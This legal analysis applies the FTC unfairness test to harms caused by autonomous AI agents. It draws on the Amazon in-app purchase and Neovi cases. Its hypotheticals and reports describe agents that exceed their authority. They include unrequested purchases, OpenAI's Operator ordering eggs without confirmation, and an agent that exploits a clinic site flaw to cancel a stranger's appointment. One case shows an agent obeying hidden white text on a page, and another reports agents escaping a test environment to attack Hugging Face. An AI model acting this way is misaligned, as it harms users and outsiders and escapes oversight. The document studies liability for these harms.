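# Applying the unfairness test to harms from autonomous AI agents

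## The unfairness test and what an AI agent is

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids business practices that are unfair to consumers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency in the United States, enforces it and can use it against a company that told no lies. Since 1994, the Act has treated a practice as unfair only if it causes consumers substantial injury, they could not reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits of the practice do not outweigh it. Lawyers call this the unfairness test.

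Congress wrote the test with sellers and shoppers in mind. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, with limited human direction. It may compare prices, fill a basket, pay, book a room or change a record, and the person it acts for may learn of the step only afterwards. Whether the unfairness test covers harm from these actions matters in practice because federal law offers little that is more specific. The news site Forkast reports that the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, found in July 2026 that there was no federal guidance specifically on agentic AI. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that would make the FTC the lead authority on consumer agents, is still a discussion draft.

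### The words of the statute

Under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), the FTC may declare an act or practice unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", the injury is "not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves", and "countervailing benefits" to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. The FTC must establish all three for its claim to succeed.

The statute does not define "act or practice", and the "or" means that a single act can qualify as well as a habit. The act must be that of a person, partnership or corporation, because the FTC can proceed only against those parties, and software is none of them. Banks, federal credit unions, airlines and common carriers are outside the FTC's jurisdiction.

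The FTC can act before harm occurs because the test covers conduct that "causes or is likely to cause" substantial injury. The word "substantial" excludes trivial or speculative harm, and its fullest explanation is still a policy statement that the FTC sent to two senators in 1980. Under that statement, substantial injury is usually loss of money, but unwarranted risks to health and safety can also qualify. Emotional upset ordinarily does not. A small loss to each of many people is enough.

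The injury must be "to consumers". The FTC's 1964 version of the test also counted injury to competitors and "other businessmen". Congress left them out in 1994, so the rule does not obviously protect a company whose records an agent wipes.

An injury is reasonably avoidable when consumers had reason to expect it and practical means to prevent or undo it. The FTC explained in 1980 that it expects consumers to look over what is on offer and turn down what is bad, and that it steps in only where a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to that free choice. The commissioners conceded that almost any injury is avoidable in some sense, for example by hiring an expert to test every product or by suing afterwards, but they did not count remedies too expensive to be practicable for an individual. The statute's word "themselves" seems to raise little difficulty when shoppers make their own choices,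 but much more when they have delegated the choice to an AI agent.

The balancing part of the test concerns a practice's net effects. A seller who leaves out complicated technical data makes products harder to compare, but may also charge less. The FTC also considers the burdens a remedy would impose, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate. The company's own profit counts only if consumers or competition also benefit from it.

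Subsection (n) does not mention intent, so a company that hurts its customers through carelessness, or through a design it honestly thought good, can break the rule as readily as one that set out to cheat them. Knowledge matters under a different subsection of the U.S. Code, 45(m), which lets the FTC seek civil penalties from companies that knew, or in some cases plainly should have known, that their conduct was unlawful.

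The unfairness test has no intent element, which gives it an advantage over the hacking laws when an agent causes harm. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer, which fits badly when software broke in and nobody told it to. *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's column for the privacy association IAPP, reports that the law professor Paul Ohm made this point to a Senate subcommittee in the autumn of 2026. But a company's knowledge can still matter in a case. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its own order against Rytr, a firm whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) lists among the reasons that the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that users would break the law with the tool. The absence of an intent element may therefore help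 the FTC less than it first appears when the harm depends on somebody else's decision.

### How the test arose

Congress left the word "unfair" vague on purpose. When it created the FTC in 1914, it banned "unfair methods of competition", and a Senate committee explained that a list would be useless, since people could always invent new practices after the law had named twenty. In 1931 the Supreme Court held that the ban required harm to competitors. In 1934 the Court took a wider view and upheld an order against a maker of penny candy whose packs tempted children to gamble for prizes, describing the children as consumers unable to protect themselves. In 1938 Congress added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which gave harm to consumers the same legal weight as harm to competitors.

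The FTC first set out how it would identify an unfair practice in a 1964 rule on cigarette labels. It would consider whether the practice offended public policy, whether it was immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it caused substantial injury. The U.S. Supreme Court appeared to approve these factors in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson Co* (1972). The case concerned trading stamps, which shoppers collected at supermarkets and gas stations and exchanged for goods. Sperry & Hutchinson, the largest issuer, used lawsuits and threats of lawsuits to shut down businesses where people could swap or sell the stamps, and the FTC ordered it to stop. The Court held that the FTC may look beyond the antitrust laws and weigh public values "like a court of equity", and it listed the cigarette factors in a footnote. The company still escaped the order, because the FTC's own opinion had relied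 on harm to competition and the Court would not let the agency's lawyers substitute a theory about consumers on appeal. The passage that made the unfairness power famous was therefore not needed to decide the case.

The FTC took encouragement from it anyway. By 1978 it had seventeen rulemakings under way, one of which nearly ended the agency. That proposed rule would have banned all television advertising aimed at children under eight, banned advertisements aimed at older children for sugary foods shown to cause tooth decay, and required disclosures or counter-advertising for other sugary foods. Advertisers, broadcasters and food companies campaigned against it, and *The Washington Post* called the FTC a "national nanny". Congress briefly cut off the agency's funding, and in 1980 it prohibited the FTC from using the unfairness power for the children's rule.

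Accounts differ on how far the FTC had brought this on itself. Beales, a former director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, says the agency had started to legislate its commissioners' personal values, with little regard for whether consumers were injured or what a ban would cost them. Herrine, in the law review article *Unfairness, Reconstructed* (2025), finds that the FTC's work was popular, that Congress had pressed for action on children's advertising, and that a newly organised business lobby turned the mood. Herrine is more convincing on the proposal itself, which Beales shortens to a ban on all advertising to children. But Beales's complaint about method is hard to dismiss, because a power to forbid whatever is "unscrupulous" gives a company little idea of what it may do.

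The FTC tried to save its unfairness power by narrowing it in a 1980 policy statement, which all five commissioners signed. The statement made consumer injury the main criterion, with the three requirements now in the statute. The commissioners dropped the "immoral or unscrupulous" factor, noting that the agency had never relied on it alone. They kept public policy as a factor and held that a very clear policy could sometimes decide a case by itself. The FTC withdrew that last claim in 1982, in a letter to two senators proposing a statutory definition, and Congress wrote the injury test into law in August 1994. The FTC may still consider established public policies as evidence, but they "may not serve as a primary basis" for finding a practice unfair. An argument that agents offend some widely shared value, without proof of injury to consumers, therefore cannot establish unfairness under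 federal law.

The agency then hardly used the power for several years, until it began applying it to "cramming", the placing of unauthorised charges on people's telephone bills. The old dispute continues over how to read the 1994 text. Beales thinks its purpose is consumer sovereignty: if people could have chosen differently and did not, the FTC should respect that. Herrine replies that Reagan-era officials added this interpretation, and that the test can equally serve to check the power sellers hold over buyers. Applied to agents, Beales's view implies that someone who handed a task to an agent has made a choice and may have to live with it, while Herrine's implies that handing over the task is itself a source of power for whoever runs the agent.

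### Unfairness and deception

Section 5 also bans deception, and most of the FTC's recent AI cases rest on that ban. A practice is deceptive if it involves a claim, omission or other conduct that matters to the buyer's decision and is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Workado, for instance, advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as trained on a broad range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained mainly on academic writing. An accurate advertisement for the same tool would have been lawful.

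Honesty does not cure an unfair practice the way it can cure a deceptive one. In *Holland Furnace*, a 1961 federal appeals court decision, a company's servicemen took apart customers' furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy parts or services. If a serviceman had explained all this frankly once the furnace was in pieces, the customer would have been under just as much pressure to buy.

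The bans on deception and unfairness overlap, and the FTC has described deception as a well-established and streamlined part of unfairness. Beales explains that because false claims hardly ever benefit anyone, the FTC need not weigh costs and benefits to prove deception, but it must do so to prove unfairness. Unfairness also covers conduct that involves no misleading claim, such as the pest control firm Orkin's decision to raise fees that its contracts had fixed, or the tractor maker International Harvester's failure to warn of a rare fuel hazard.

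The present FTC plainly prefers to rely on deception, the shorter route. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement that treats AI companies steering their systems against users' reasonable expectations as a problem of deception (FTC, 2026). But a second proposal, on personalised prices, also treats concealing such pricing as possibly unfair, because people cannot avoid a higher price when they do not know it was set for them, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. For agents, the choice between the two theories depends fairly clearly on whether anyone made a promise. If an operator promises that its agent always asks before it pays, and the agent does not, deception is easier to prove. If nobody promised anything, the FTC has to rely on unfairness.

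### Other bodies with similar powers

Other federal agencies and most states enforce the same or similar standards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau polices "unfair, deceptive, or abusive" practices in consumer finance, including at banks outside the FTC's jurisdiction, and its definition of "unfair" closely follows the FTC's. The Department of Transportation has a similar power over airlines. Most states have their own statutes, many of which let injured people sue, as the FTC Act does not. Many states also still use the 1964 cigarette factors, so a state court may find a practice unfair because it is oppressive or contrary to public policy, even if it is not unfair under the federal test.

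### Agents and the parties around them

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the most useful definition of an AI agent for legal purposes. It defines an agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a series of actions, with a language model determining the actions, their order and their number while the system is running. Nobody writes the steps beforehand, so people at the company may be unable to point to a decision to take the step that caused the harm. The damage an agent can do depends on its tools, which are the operations the model can trigger, such as web requests, emails, database changes and payments. The significance of a step also depends on what came before it. For example, opening a checkout page is routine if the user has asked the agent to buy an item, but alarming if the user has only asked the price.

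An AI agent's autonomy is a matter of degree and a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without its user, and separates it from capability, or how well the agent performs. A very capable agent may have almost no autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action. The paper sorts agents by the user's role, from directing everything to only watching. Near the watching end, the user is an approver, who is involved only when the agent needs approval. A confirmation step is a point at which the agent must stop and get that approval. Because a company decides whether to build one and when it applies, the FTC could call its absence a practice. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, reports that most agents are still not fully autonomous.

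Every agent involves several parties. The developer trains the model or builds the agent. The operator, often the same company, offers the agent to the public, sets its defaults and usually charges the user. The user is the person the agent acts for. A merchant sells what the agent buys, and a payment firm, such as a bank or card network, moves the money. An outsider is anyone else who is affected by the agent's actions without having agreed to anything.

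When a traveller books a holiday through a human travel agent, those are the two parties that matter in ordinary agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a law paper, points out that when the agent is software, the developer is always present too, because it fixed in advance what the agent can and will do. The paper also treats the agent as an actor in society and no longer a mere tool. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson rejects that description. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026), his position is that giving software the power to act does not make it responsible.

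One company can also fill several of these roles. An online marketplace with its own shopping agent is both operator and merchant, and may be the payment firm too. Different regulators also oversee different companies. In the holiday example, the FTC could pursue the operator, while the Department of Transportation oversees the airline and financial regulators oversee the bank.

### Four invented cases

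Four invented cases, each with its own difficulty, cover most of the ground.

**The unwanted purchase.** A user asks a shopping agent what a new pump for her dishwasher would cost. The agent finds one for $140 and orders it with the card details saved in the operator's app. The app has a setting that makes the agent ask before it pays, but the operator leaves it off by default. She notices the charge four days later. The merchant will take the pump back for a $25 fee, and she has to post it. Several thousand other users have had a similar experience that year, and the operator has their complaints on file. Nobody lied to her, and the order looked valid to the merchant. The worry is common enough that Kiplinger, a personal finance magazine, published advice on it in November 2026, *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*

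**The steered agent.** A user asks an agent to buy one month of an online language course. The seller's page shows a monthly price of $15. It also contains white text on a white background, invisible to people but readable by software, stating that the customer has requested the annual plan. The agent buys the annual plan for $150, and the seller refuses a refund. This page is a dark pattern, an interface designed to lead people, or their agents, into choices they would not otherwise make. The seller is easy to fault, but it is harder to judge the operator, who did not write the hidden text but released an agent that the text could steer.

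**The steering agent.** A user asks a travel agent app for a decent hotel near a conference. One hotel chain pays the operator a commission, and the operator has tuned the agent to favour it. The agent lists the chain's hotel first and says only that a cheaper place next door has mixed reviews. The user approves the booking when the agent asks him to confirm, and pays $40 a night more than he needed to for three nights. Under the July 2026 proposal, this looks like deception unless the operator had disclosed the arrangement clearly enough to change what users expect. Consumer groups doubt that people will be on their guard. Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* warns that agents get more data and trust than earlier software but carry less responsibility.

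**The outsider.** A user asks an agent to get him an early appointment at a clinic that is fully booked. The agent exploits a flaw in the clinic's booking page to cancel another patient's appointment and give the user the slot. The user is pleased, not knowing how the agent got it. The other patient waits six more weeks and pays for a private consultation in the meantime, and the clinic spends two days repairing its calendar. Neither the patient nor the clinic has ever dealt with the operator. The patient is a person buying health care and the clinic is a business, a difference that may matter a great deal under a statute that protects "consumers".

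This last case has a real counterpart. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. California sued under its own law against unfair and unlawful business practices and also claimed public nuisance, so it does not have to satisfy 45(n). OpenAI's spokesman answered that the state was singling out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The FTC has reportedly opened its own investigation. The attack could be harder to fit into consumer law than the clinic case because OpenAI was running its own tests and the agents were not working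 for any user.

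## Unauthorized purchases: the children's in-app purchase case as precedent

The case closest to the unwanted dishwasher pump involved children who spent their parents' money in tablet games. The FTC sued Amazon in July 2014 for billing the parents, and in April 2016 John Coughenour, a federal judge in Seattle, ruled the billing unfair under 45(n). Google settled the same kind of complaint by agreeing to refund up to $19 million, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, and Apple also settled. Amazon fought its case, so the judge had to give reasons on each part of the test.

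### How the charges arose

Amazon's Appstore offers other companies' apps for Android devices and Amazon's Kindle Fire tablets. Many of its children's games cost nothing to download and were labeled "FREE". During play, the games offered children imaginary items, such as a "can of stars", and pressing a button marked "Get Item" could charge real money to the payment details a parent had already stored with Amazon. *Federal Court Finds Amazon Liable for Kids’ In-App Purchases*, an account of the ruling by the law firm Kelley Drye, reports that single charges usually ranged from $0.99 to $99.99, with no limit on the total. Amazon kept 30% of each sale.

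Amazon tightened its password rules in steps. When it introduced in-app charges in November 2011, it required no password unless a parent had found and turned on the parental controls. In March 2012, after many complaints, it began requiring one for any single charge of $20 or more, but a child could still spend any amount through smaller charges. From February 2013 it also required a password for a second purchase made within five minutes of the first. But entering the password once then allowed further purchases without it for a period that the FTC put at between 15 minutes and an hour. The FTC alleged that Amazon did not tell parents about this period.

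Parents who noticed a charge faced Amazon's stated policy that in-app purchases were final. The company refunded many of them but sent mixed messages. Amazon gave the court five complaints with its replies. Its staff cited the no-returns policy in two replies and called the refund a one-time courtesy in a third.

### Consent and authority

Amazon first asked the judge to dismiss the case. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2014), Judge Coughenour refused and answered two arguments that an operator of AI agents would probably want to reuse.

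The FTC's complaint alleged that Amazon had billed parents without their "express informed consent", meaning clear agreement to a specific charge by a person who knows its terms. Amazon called this a new legal standard and accused the FTC of trying to "legislate by litigation". The judge saw no meaningful difference between a charge made without express informed consent and an unauthorised charge, and noted that section 45(n) mentions neither consent nor authorisation. A charge without consent is therefore good evidence of an injury that people could not reasonably avoid, but it does not by itself violate the statute.

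Amazon also argued from agency law that a child playing on a parent's tablet had the parent's authority to buy. That authority could be actual, meaning permission the parent really gave, or apparent, meaning permission an outsider could reasonably infer from the parent's behaviour. Coughenour was sceptical because courts in FTC cases generally use agency law to decide whether a company is responsible for the people who work for it, and rarely to bind consumers. An appeals court had identified one exception, a 1991 case about a credit card for aircraft expenses, but that result depended on aviation customs as well as on the cardholder handing over the card. In another case, the same appeals court had held that people who connected a phone line to a computer did not thereby authorise whatever charges appeared on the line.

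He left the question open in 2014 because the answer depended largely on Amazon's terms of use, which he could not consider at that stage. But he wrote that he was "not inclined to extend apparent authority to child users" without better legal support. He also held that Amazon had not shown that authorisation would defeat an unfairness claim, though he thought the FTC would usually need to prove either deception or a lack of authorisation.

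### The findings of 2016

According to Carrier Management (2016), an insurance trade publication, the judge's analysis of injury relied on the millions of dollars Amazon had billed with no mechanism for consent, the thousands of complaints, and the time customers had spent seeking refunds. Most of the charges were small, but there were a great many of them.

Amazon argued that it gave refunds freely, so nobody had lost anything. The judge replied that this "conflates complaints with the total universe of injury", and the FTC later quoted the passage in its advice to businesses. Given the store's design, many parents probably never noticed the charges and so would not have asked for refunds. The judge also counted the time parents spent seeking refunds as an injury. In 2014 he had already cited rulings that an eventual refund does not make the original injury avoidable.

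The disclosures failed because parents were unlikely to see or understand them. The words "In-App Purchasing" appeared on an app's page in the same font and colour as the rest of the text, but in smaller type. They linked to an explanation, but nothing such as underlining showed this. According to the complaint, customers had to scroll down the page to find the earlier notice, and Amazon took a year and a half to add a pop-up with key details. Even the password prompts gave no notice that one password could cover several charges. Amazon argued that a reasonable customer would have noticed the risk and avoided it. The judge thought it unreasonable to expect people to foresee charges in an app labelled "FREE", and found that consumers were generally unaware of the possibility until June 2014.

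Amazon argued that buying without a password benefited customers because they like a seamless experience. The judge was willing to assume that people prefer convenience, but he held that asking for consent does not interfere with it, and that one clear request at the start might even be smoother than Amazon's unpredictable prompts.

Other judges may find the ruling persuasive, but it does not bind them, because one trial judge made it and the dispute ended before an appeals court could review it. In February 2017, Judge Coughenour let Amazon postpone the refunds during its appeal and conceded "a small amount of room for debate," according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting Amazon's Motion to Stay Monetary Relief*. He still thought Amazon was wrong to argue on appeal that its refund policy made the harm avoidable and was a benefit in its own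 right.

### Refunds without an injunction

The FTC also sought an injunction requiring Amazon to get permission before future charges, with 20 years of oversight, but the judge refused. An injunction exists to prevent future violations, so the FTC had to show more than a possibility that Amazon would offend again. Amazon had improved its process, and the judge saw no "cognizable danger of recurring violation" (quoted in Proskauer, 2016). An AI agent's operator that adds a confirmation step after the FTC starts asking questions could hope for the same outcome. It would still have to answer for earlier charges, but the FTC might have no say over how the agent works afterwards.

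Fortune (2016) reported that the FTC estimated the unauthorised charges at $86 million and asked for a single payment of $26.5 million. In November 2016 the judge called that sum too uncertain and told Amazon to notify customers and repay those who claimed. Both sides appealed, the FTC over the injunction and Amazon over liability. Amazon dropped its appeal in April 2017. THE Journal's *Amazon to Refund $70 Million for In-App Purchases Made by Kids* (2017) reports that more than $70 million in purchases made between November 2011 and May 2016 might qualify for refunds. Parents had twelve months to claim. The total is the most Amazon could owe and doesn't show how many parents claimed.

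The FTC could not get refunds in the same way today. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision the agency had long used to sue companies directly in federal court does not let it recover money for consumers.

### The dishwasher pump under the same test

In the hypothetical case of the $140 pump, injury is the easiest part of the test to prove. The user had asked only for a price and agreed to nothing, so under the judge's reasoning the injury occurred when the charge went through. If she returns the pump, she still loses the $25 fee, the postage and her time. If 4,000 users paid that fee, they would lose $100,000 in total even if they all returned the goods.

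The operator can argue more plausibly than Amazon could that customers would notice the charge, because few people overlook the delivery of a pump. That argument is much weaker when the agent has bought a subscription or a digital download.

The question of avoidability is harder. The operator had left the confirmation step off by default, in almost the same way that Amazon in 2011 offered parental controls that a parent had to find and switch on. The judge declined to consider those controls in 2014 because the complaint did not mention them. In 2016, with a full record, he still found the injury unavoidable, mainly because parents did not know there was anything to guard against. A person who installs a shopping agent and gives it a card knows that it can buy things, so the operator will argue that she was warned.

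The better answer is that the user knew the agent could buy on request but had no reason to think it would treat a question about price as an order. How far a court accepts this would depend on evidence the FTC would have to collect, such as what the sign-up screens showed and how many users found the setting. The complaints on file prove that the operator knew of the problem, but if users had complained loudly enough in public, the operator could argue that newer customers knew of it too.

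The operator has a weak argument that the benefits to users outweigh the harm. Leaving the confirmation setting off saves each user a tap. The agent can search and compare without interruption and ask once, at the point of payment, so the judge's answer to Amazon closely fits this case. A user who wanted only a price got no benefit from the purchase.

### How an agent differs from a child

A child making in-app purchases and an AI agent making unauthorized purchases both spend money using credentials that the account holder stored. In both cases, the defendant built the system and could have asked the account holder first. The cases differ because an agent's purpose is to act for its user, who chose it and gave it her card so that it could shop, whereas people do not buy tablets so that children can spend money on them.

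Choosing to use an agent weakens the FTC's case only to the extent that the choice makes the user aware of the risk that later causes harm. Parents also made choices when they stored a card with Amazon, downloaded the game and handed over the tablet, but they did not know that a free game could spend money. Any knowledge that comes with choosing an agent is the difference that bears most directly on the holding, because the finding on avoidability rested on what parents did not know. This difference will probably matter more as people get used to agents and hear more stories about them.

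Whether a purchase is authorised depends on what the user asked the agent to do. If she tells it to buy a pump for under $150 and it buys one that does not fit, she has authorised a purchase and her complaint is about how the agent carried it out. The Amazon ruling gives her little help because it concerned charges nobody had consented to. If she asked only for the price, the agent's general purpose does not authorise it to buy. Travel agents book trips for a living, but they may not book one for a customer who has asked only for a quote. In the aircraft case, which Coughenour quoted, the appeals court said that a cardholder creates express or implied authority only by showing "consent to the particular transactions", and a user who asked only for a price has not shown that consent.

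Someone who gives an agent a standing instruction to keep the house stocked with coffee has knowingly agreed to a series of purchases without seeing any of the charges. If express informed consent means the same as ordinary authorisation, as the judge held in the Amazon case, then an instruction that sets a price limit and a rough frequency could well be enough. If the FTC required approval for every bag, it would be asking for more than the Amazon case did and would take away most of what the user wanted from the agent.

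An operator's control over its agent also helps the FTC, since Amazon could not control what children did, only what happened when they pressed the button. An operator decides which tools the agent can use and can block payment until the user approves. But Amazon also billed the customer and kept a share of the payment, while an operator may only pass card details to a merchant, who makes the charge. In that case the user still has not consented, but it is harder to prove that the operator caused the injury. Kelley Drye reads the ruling as applying to a company that knew or should have known of the charges, profited from them and was slow to respond. The pump operator had complaints on file and did nothing, but whether it profited depends on how it makes its money.

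### The egg order

An AI agent has already made an unauthorized purchase. In February 2025, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, by asking it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and giving it his address. Operator ordered a dozen eggs through the delivery service Instacart and charged him $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. OpenAI had said the agent would ask for confirmation before buying anything, but it did not.

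OpenAI accepted that the agent had made a mistake. In a reprint of the Washington Post column, the company said it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The word "occasionally" would interest a regulator because it suggests that OpenAI knew of other failures.

In the pump case, the FTC could point to a default that the operator had chosen. Here the confirmation step existed and was switched on, so the FTC would have to object to how often it failed. One $31 order is not a substantial injury, so the agency would need evidence of many such orders or of a risk of them. The argument that the user could not reasonably have avoided the injury is stronger. Fowler had good reason to rely on the confirmation and could not have known it would fail. He also could not have withheld his credentials, because the agent needed his logins to search the grocery services. A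 user who gives an agent that kind of access cannot let it look at prices without also letting it order. OpenAI had also made a promise, so a deception claim might be quicker.

A company in OpenAI's position could argue that no software works every time and that a useful agent's benefits outweigh a rare mistaken order. That argument is serious if the remaining failures are expensive to fix, but OpenAI weakened it soon after the complaint by announcing stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests. According to AARP, the organisation for older Americans, ChatGPT's later agent mode asks permission before a purchase and refuses bank transfers. These changes suggest that the precaution was affordable.

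### Who bears the loss

Before the FTC gets involved, payment law determines whether a user gets her money back from the bank. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, cover electronic payments from bank accounts, including debit card payments. A consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft owes at most $50 for unauthorised transfers. If she waits longer, she may owe up to $500, and she risks owing more if she ignores her statement for over 60 days.

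These limits protect her only if the transfer was unauthorised. Under the Act, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished" the card, code or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. The official commentary on Regulation E applies the exclusion to a relative or co-worker who goes beyond the permission given, so the consumer bears the whole loss.

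A bank could argue that it owes the user of an agent nothing because the payment counts as authorised. She furnished the means of access by typing her card details into the operator's app, and the agent then went further than she wanted, as a co-worker with a borrowed card might. The bank could also argue that software is not a "person", a word that Regulation E reserves for human beings and organisations, so the user started the payment herself with a tool.

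A court could decline to apply the exclusion to an AI agent's purchase. Congress wrote it for people whom the consumer knows and can ask for the money, and a user who asks an agent only for a price has not lent it her card to make a purchase. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if a thief obtained the card by fraud, so a transfer by a fake shopping agent that harvests card details should be unauthorised too. When a legitimate agent makes a mistake, the argument that the transfer was authorised looks stronger on the present text.

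Credit cards come under a different law, the Truth in Lending Act, which caps the holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. But use by someone with apparent authority counts as authorised, and the agent may well have seemed to have that authority to a merchant who received a normal order with the right card details. A credit card holder can also dispute a charge for goods she did not accept, so a user who refuses the pump or promptly sends it back is better off if she had saved a credit card in the app rather than a debit card.

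Contract law mostly favours the merchant as well. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew of their actions. The Act's official comment describes the program as a tool and holds whoever employs it generally responsible for the results, though the drafters foresaw in 1999 that software might become autonomous and left courts room to adapt.

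Under certain conditions, the Act lets an individual escape a contract made by mistake if the other side's program gave her no chance to correct the error. That provision fits a person who types 11 for 1 on a website. It does not fit the pump, because the program acting on the user's side made the error. She might still argue that the operator, not she, employed the tool. The federal E-SIGN Act leaves some room for this argument, because it upholds contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's act is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

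A payment can be authorised under Regulation E and still be unfair, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act divides a loss between a customer and her bank, while the question under 45(n) is whether a business caused that loss. Judge Coughenour noted that Congress meant the FTC's reading of Section 5 to prevail over state law, so a valid state-law contract with the merchant does not shield the operator from an unfairness claim either.

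The weaker the user's rights against her bank, the stronger the case for unfairness. If she cannot get the $140 back from the bank, her injury is larger and she has one fewer practical way to undo it. A refund from a third party such as the bank does little to help the operator. In the 2014 order the judge relied on *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), where an appeals court held that consumers had suffered an unavoidable injury even if their banks eventually restored the money. An operator would be in a much better position if, unlike Amazon, it spotted mistaken orders itself, reversed them without waiting for a complaint and paid the return costs, because that would remove nearly everything the judge counted as injury.

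### The card companies' guarantees

Card companies have begun to offer their own protection. In April 2026 American Express announced cover for mistaken purchases by registered AI agents (Fortune, 2026). American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limits this cover to "eligible" customers who authorised a registered agent to make a purchase, and the agent must have sent American Express proof of what the customer intended. The company described all of this as a future offering, and the specifications for registering agents were still under development.

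Those terms would help the user whose agent bought a pump that did not fit, because the order could be compared with the user's instruction. They would probably not help the user who asked only for a price, because she never authorised a purchase and the agent would have no genuine intent to pass on. The guarantee therefore covers errors in requested purchases better than purchases nobody requested, which are closest to the harm in the Amazon case.

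Other networks have promised less. Mastercard told Payments Dive that its agent payment service would carry the same fraud protection and dispute resolution as its cards, but those protections depend on the same distinction between authorised and unauthorised use. Visa's chief executive said only that its rules would evolve.

Better records could make disputes easier to settle. American Express is building a system to check a customer's limits and preferences before an agent pays, according to Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026). Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the information each party to a transaction received, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that this does not help a user whose agent bought something she had not approved. For now, a bank may be able to see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, a problem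 discussed at a banking conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Records of what the shopper authorised would be the FTC's best proof of whether she consented.

Some banks would rather keep agents away from cards altogether. A coalition of global banks warned in September that agent shopping could outpace consumer protections and expose card details (Revell, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, 2026). JPMorgan Chase now blocks agents from shopping with its credit cards when customers have given them the card (PYMNTS, *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*, 2026). That would have stopped the pump order if the user's card came from Chase and the bank had recognised the buyer as software. It would also stop purchases that users want, and customers of other banks still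 depend on whether their operator chose to make the agent ask before buying.

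## Whose practice is it when the software chose the step?

Only people and companies can engage in an "act or practice" under the FTC Act. If an agent orders a dishwasher pump nobody wanted, the FTC would have to name something the operator did earlier and prove that it caused the loss or was likely to cause it.

Nobody at either company chose the purchase in the pump case or the cancellation in the clinic case, but people at both made earlier decisions that could be named as the practice. In the pump case, the operator connected the agent to a payment tool, stored the user's card where the agent could reach it, shipped the confirmation step switched off, and kept it off after thousands of users complained. In the clinic case, where an agent cancelled a stranger's appointment to free a slot for its user, the operator let the agent send commands to other people's websites and may have released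 it without testing what it does when a site has a security flaw.

How broadly the FTC describes the practice affects what it must prove. If it challenges the release of an unreliable agent, it can easily show causation, but the company can weigh the whole product's benefits against the harm. If it challenges only the missing confirmation step, the company has to defend that one omission. The FTC would then need evidence that the step would have prevented the losses, and the company could reply that users approve any prompt they see. The narrower charge suits the pump case, because a user who had asked only for a price would very likely have refused a request to pay $140.

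### Fraud by a company's customers

Companies accused of this kind of harm often blame somebody or something else. A federal appeals court considered a version of that defence in the Neovi case, which Judge Coughenour later relied on against Amazon. From 2000 to 2006 the software company Neovi ran Qchex, a website where registered users could create cheques and send them by post or email. To register, a person entered a name, an email address and a password, clicked a link and typed in bank account details. For most of those years Qchex did not check that the bank account belonged to that person. It then produced a cheque that met US banking rules and needed no signature, and staff at an affiliated company printed and posted the paper ones.

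Bank account details are easy to get, and fraudsters used Qchex to draw on strangers' accounts. Qchex froze more than 13,750 user accounts for fraud. Those users had created nearly 155,000 cheques worth over $402 million, more than half the value of all cheques drawn through the site. The victims included Goldman Sachs, the University of Chicago and the FTC.

Qchex argued that it had not created any cheques, since it had nothing to print without a user's input. McKeown (2010), writing for the appeals court in *FTC v. Neovi, Inc*, answered that by this logic a publishing house does not produce books, because authors supply the words. Users and Qchex had both contributed, and one violation can have more than one perpetrator. Qchex had built and controlled the system and knew how high the fraud rate was, and its president testified that he had expected fraudulent use from the beginning. The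 FTC did not have to prove that Qchex actually knew of the harm. It was enough that the company's practices contributed to other people's schemes and that the injury was "a predictable consequence" of those practices.

The court also found that Qchex caused harm "through its own deeds", by creating and delivering cheques it had not verified, and said it was not punishing the company for helping criminals. It did not decide whether the FTC Act covers aiding and abetting, which companies had disputed. Under this reasoning, the FTC can charge a company that operates agents with carrying out transactions it had not checked, without needing to treat the agent as a wrongdoer the company assisted.

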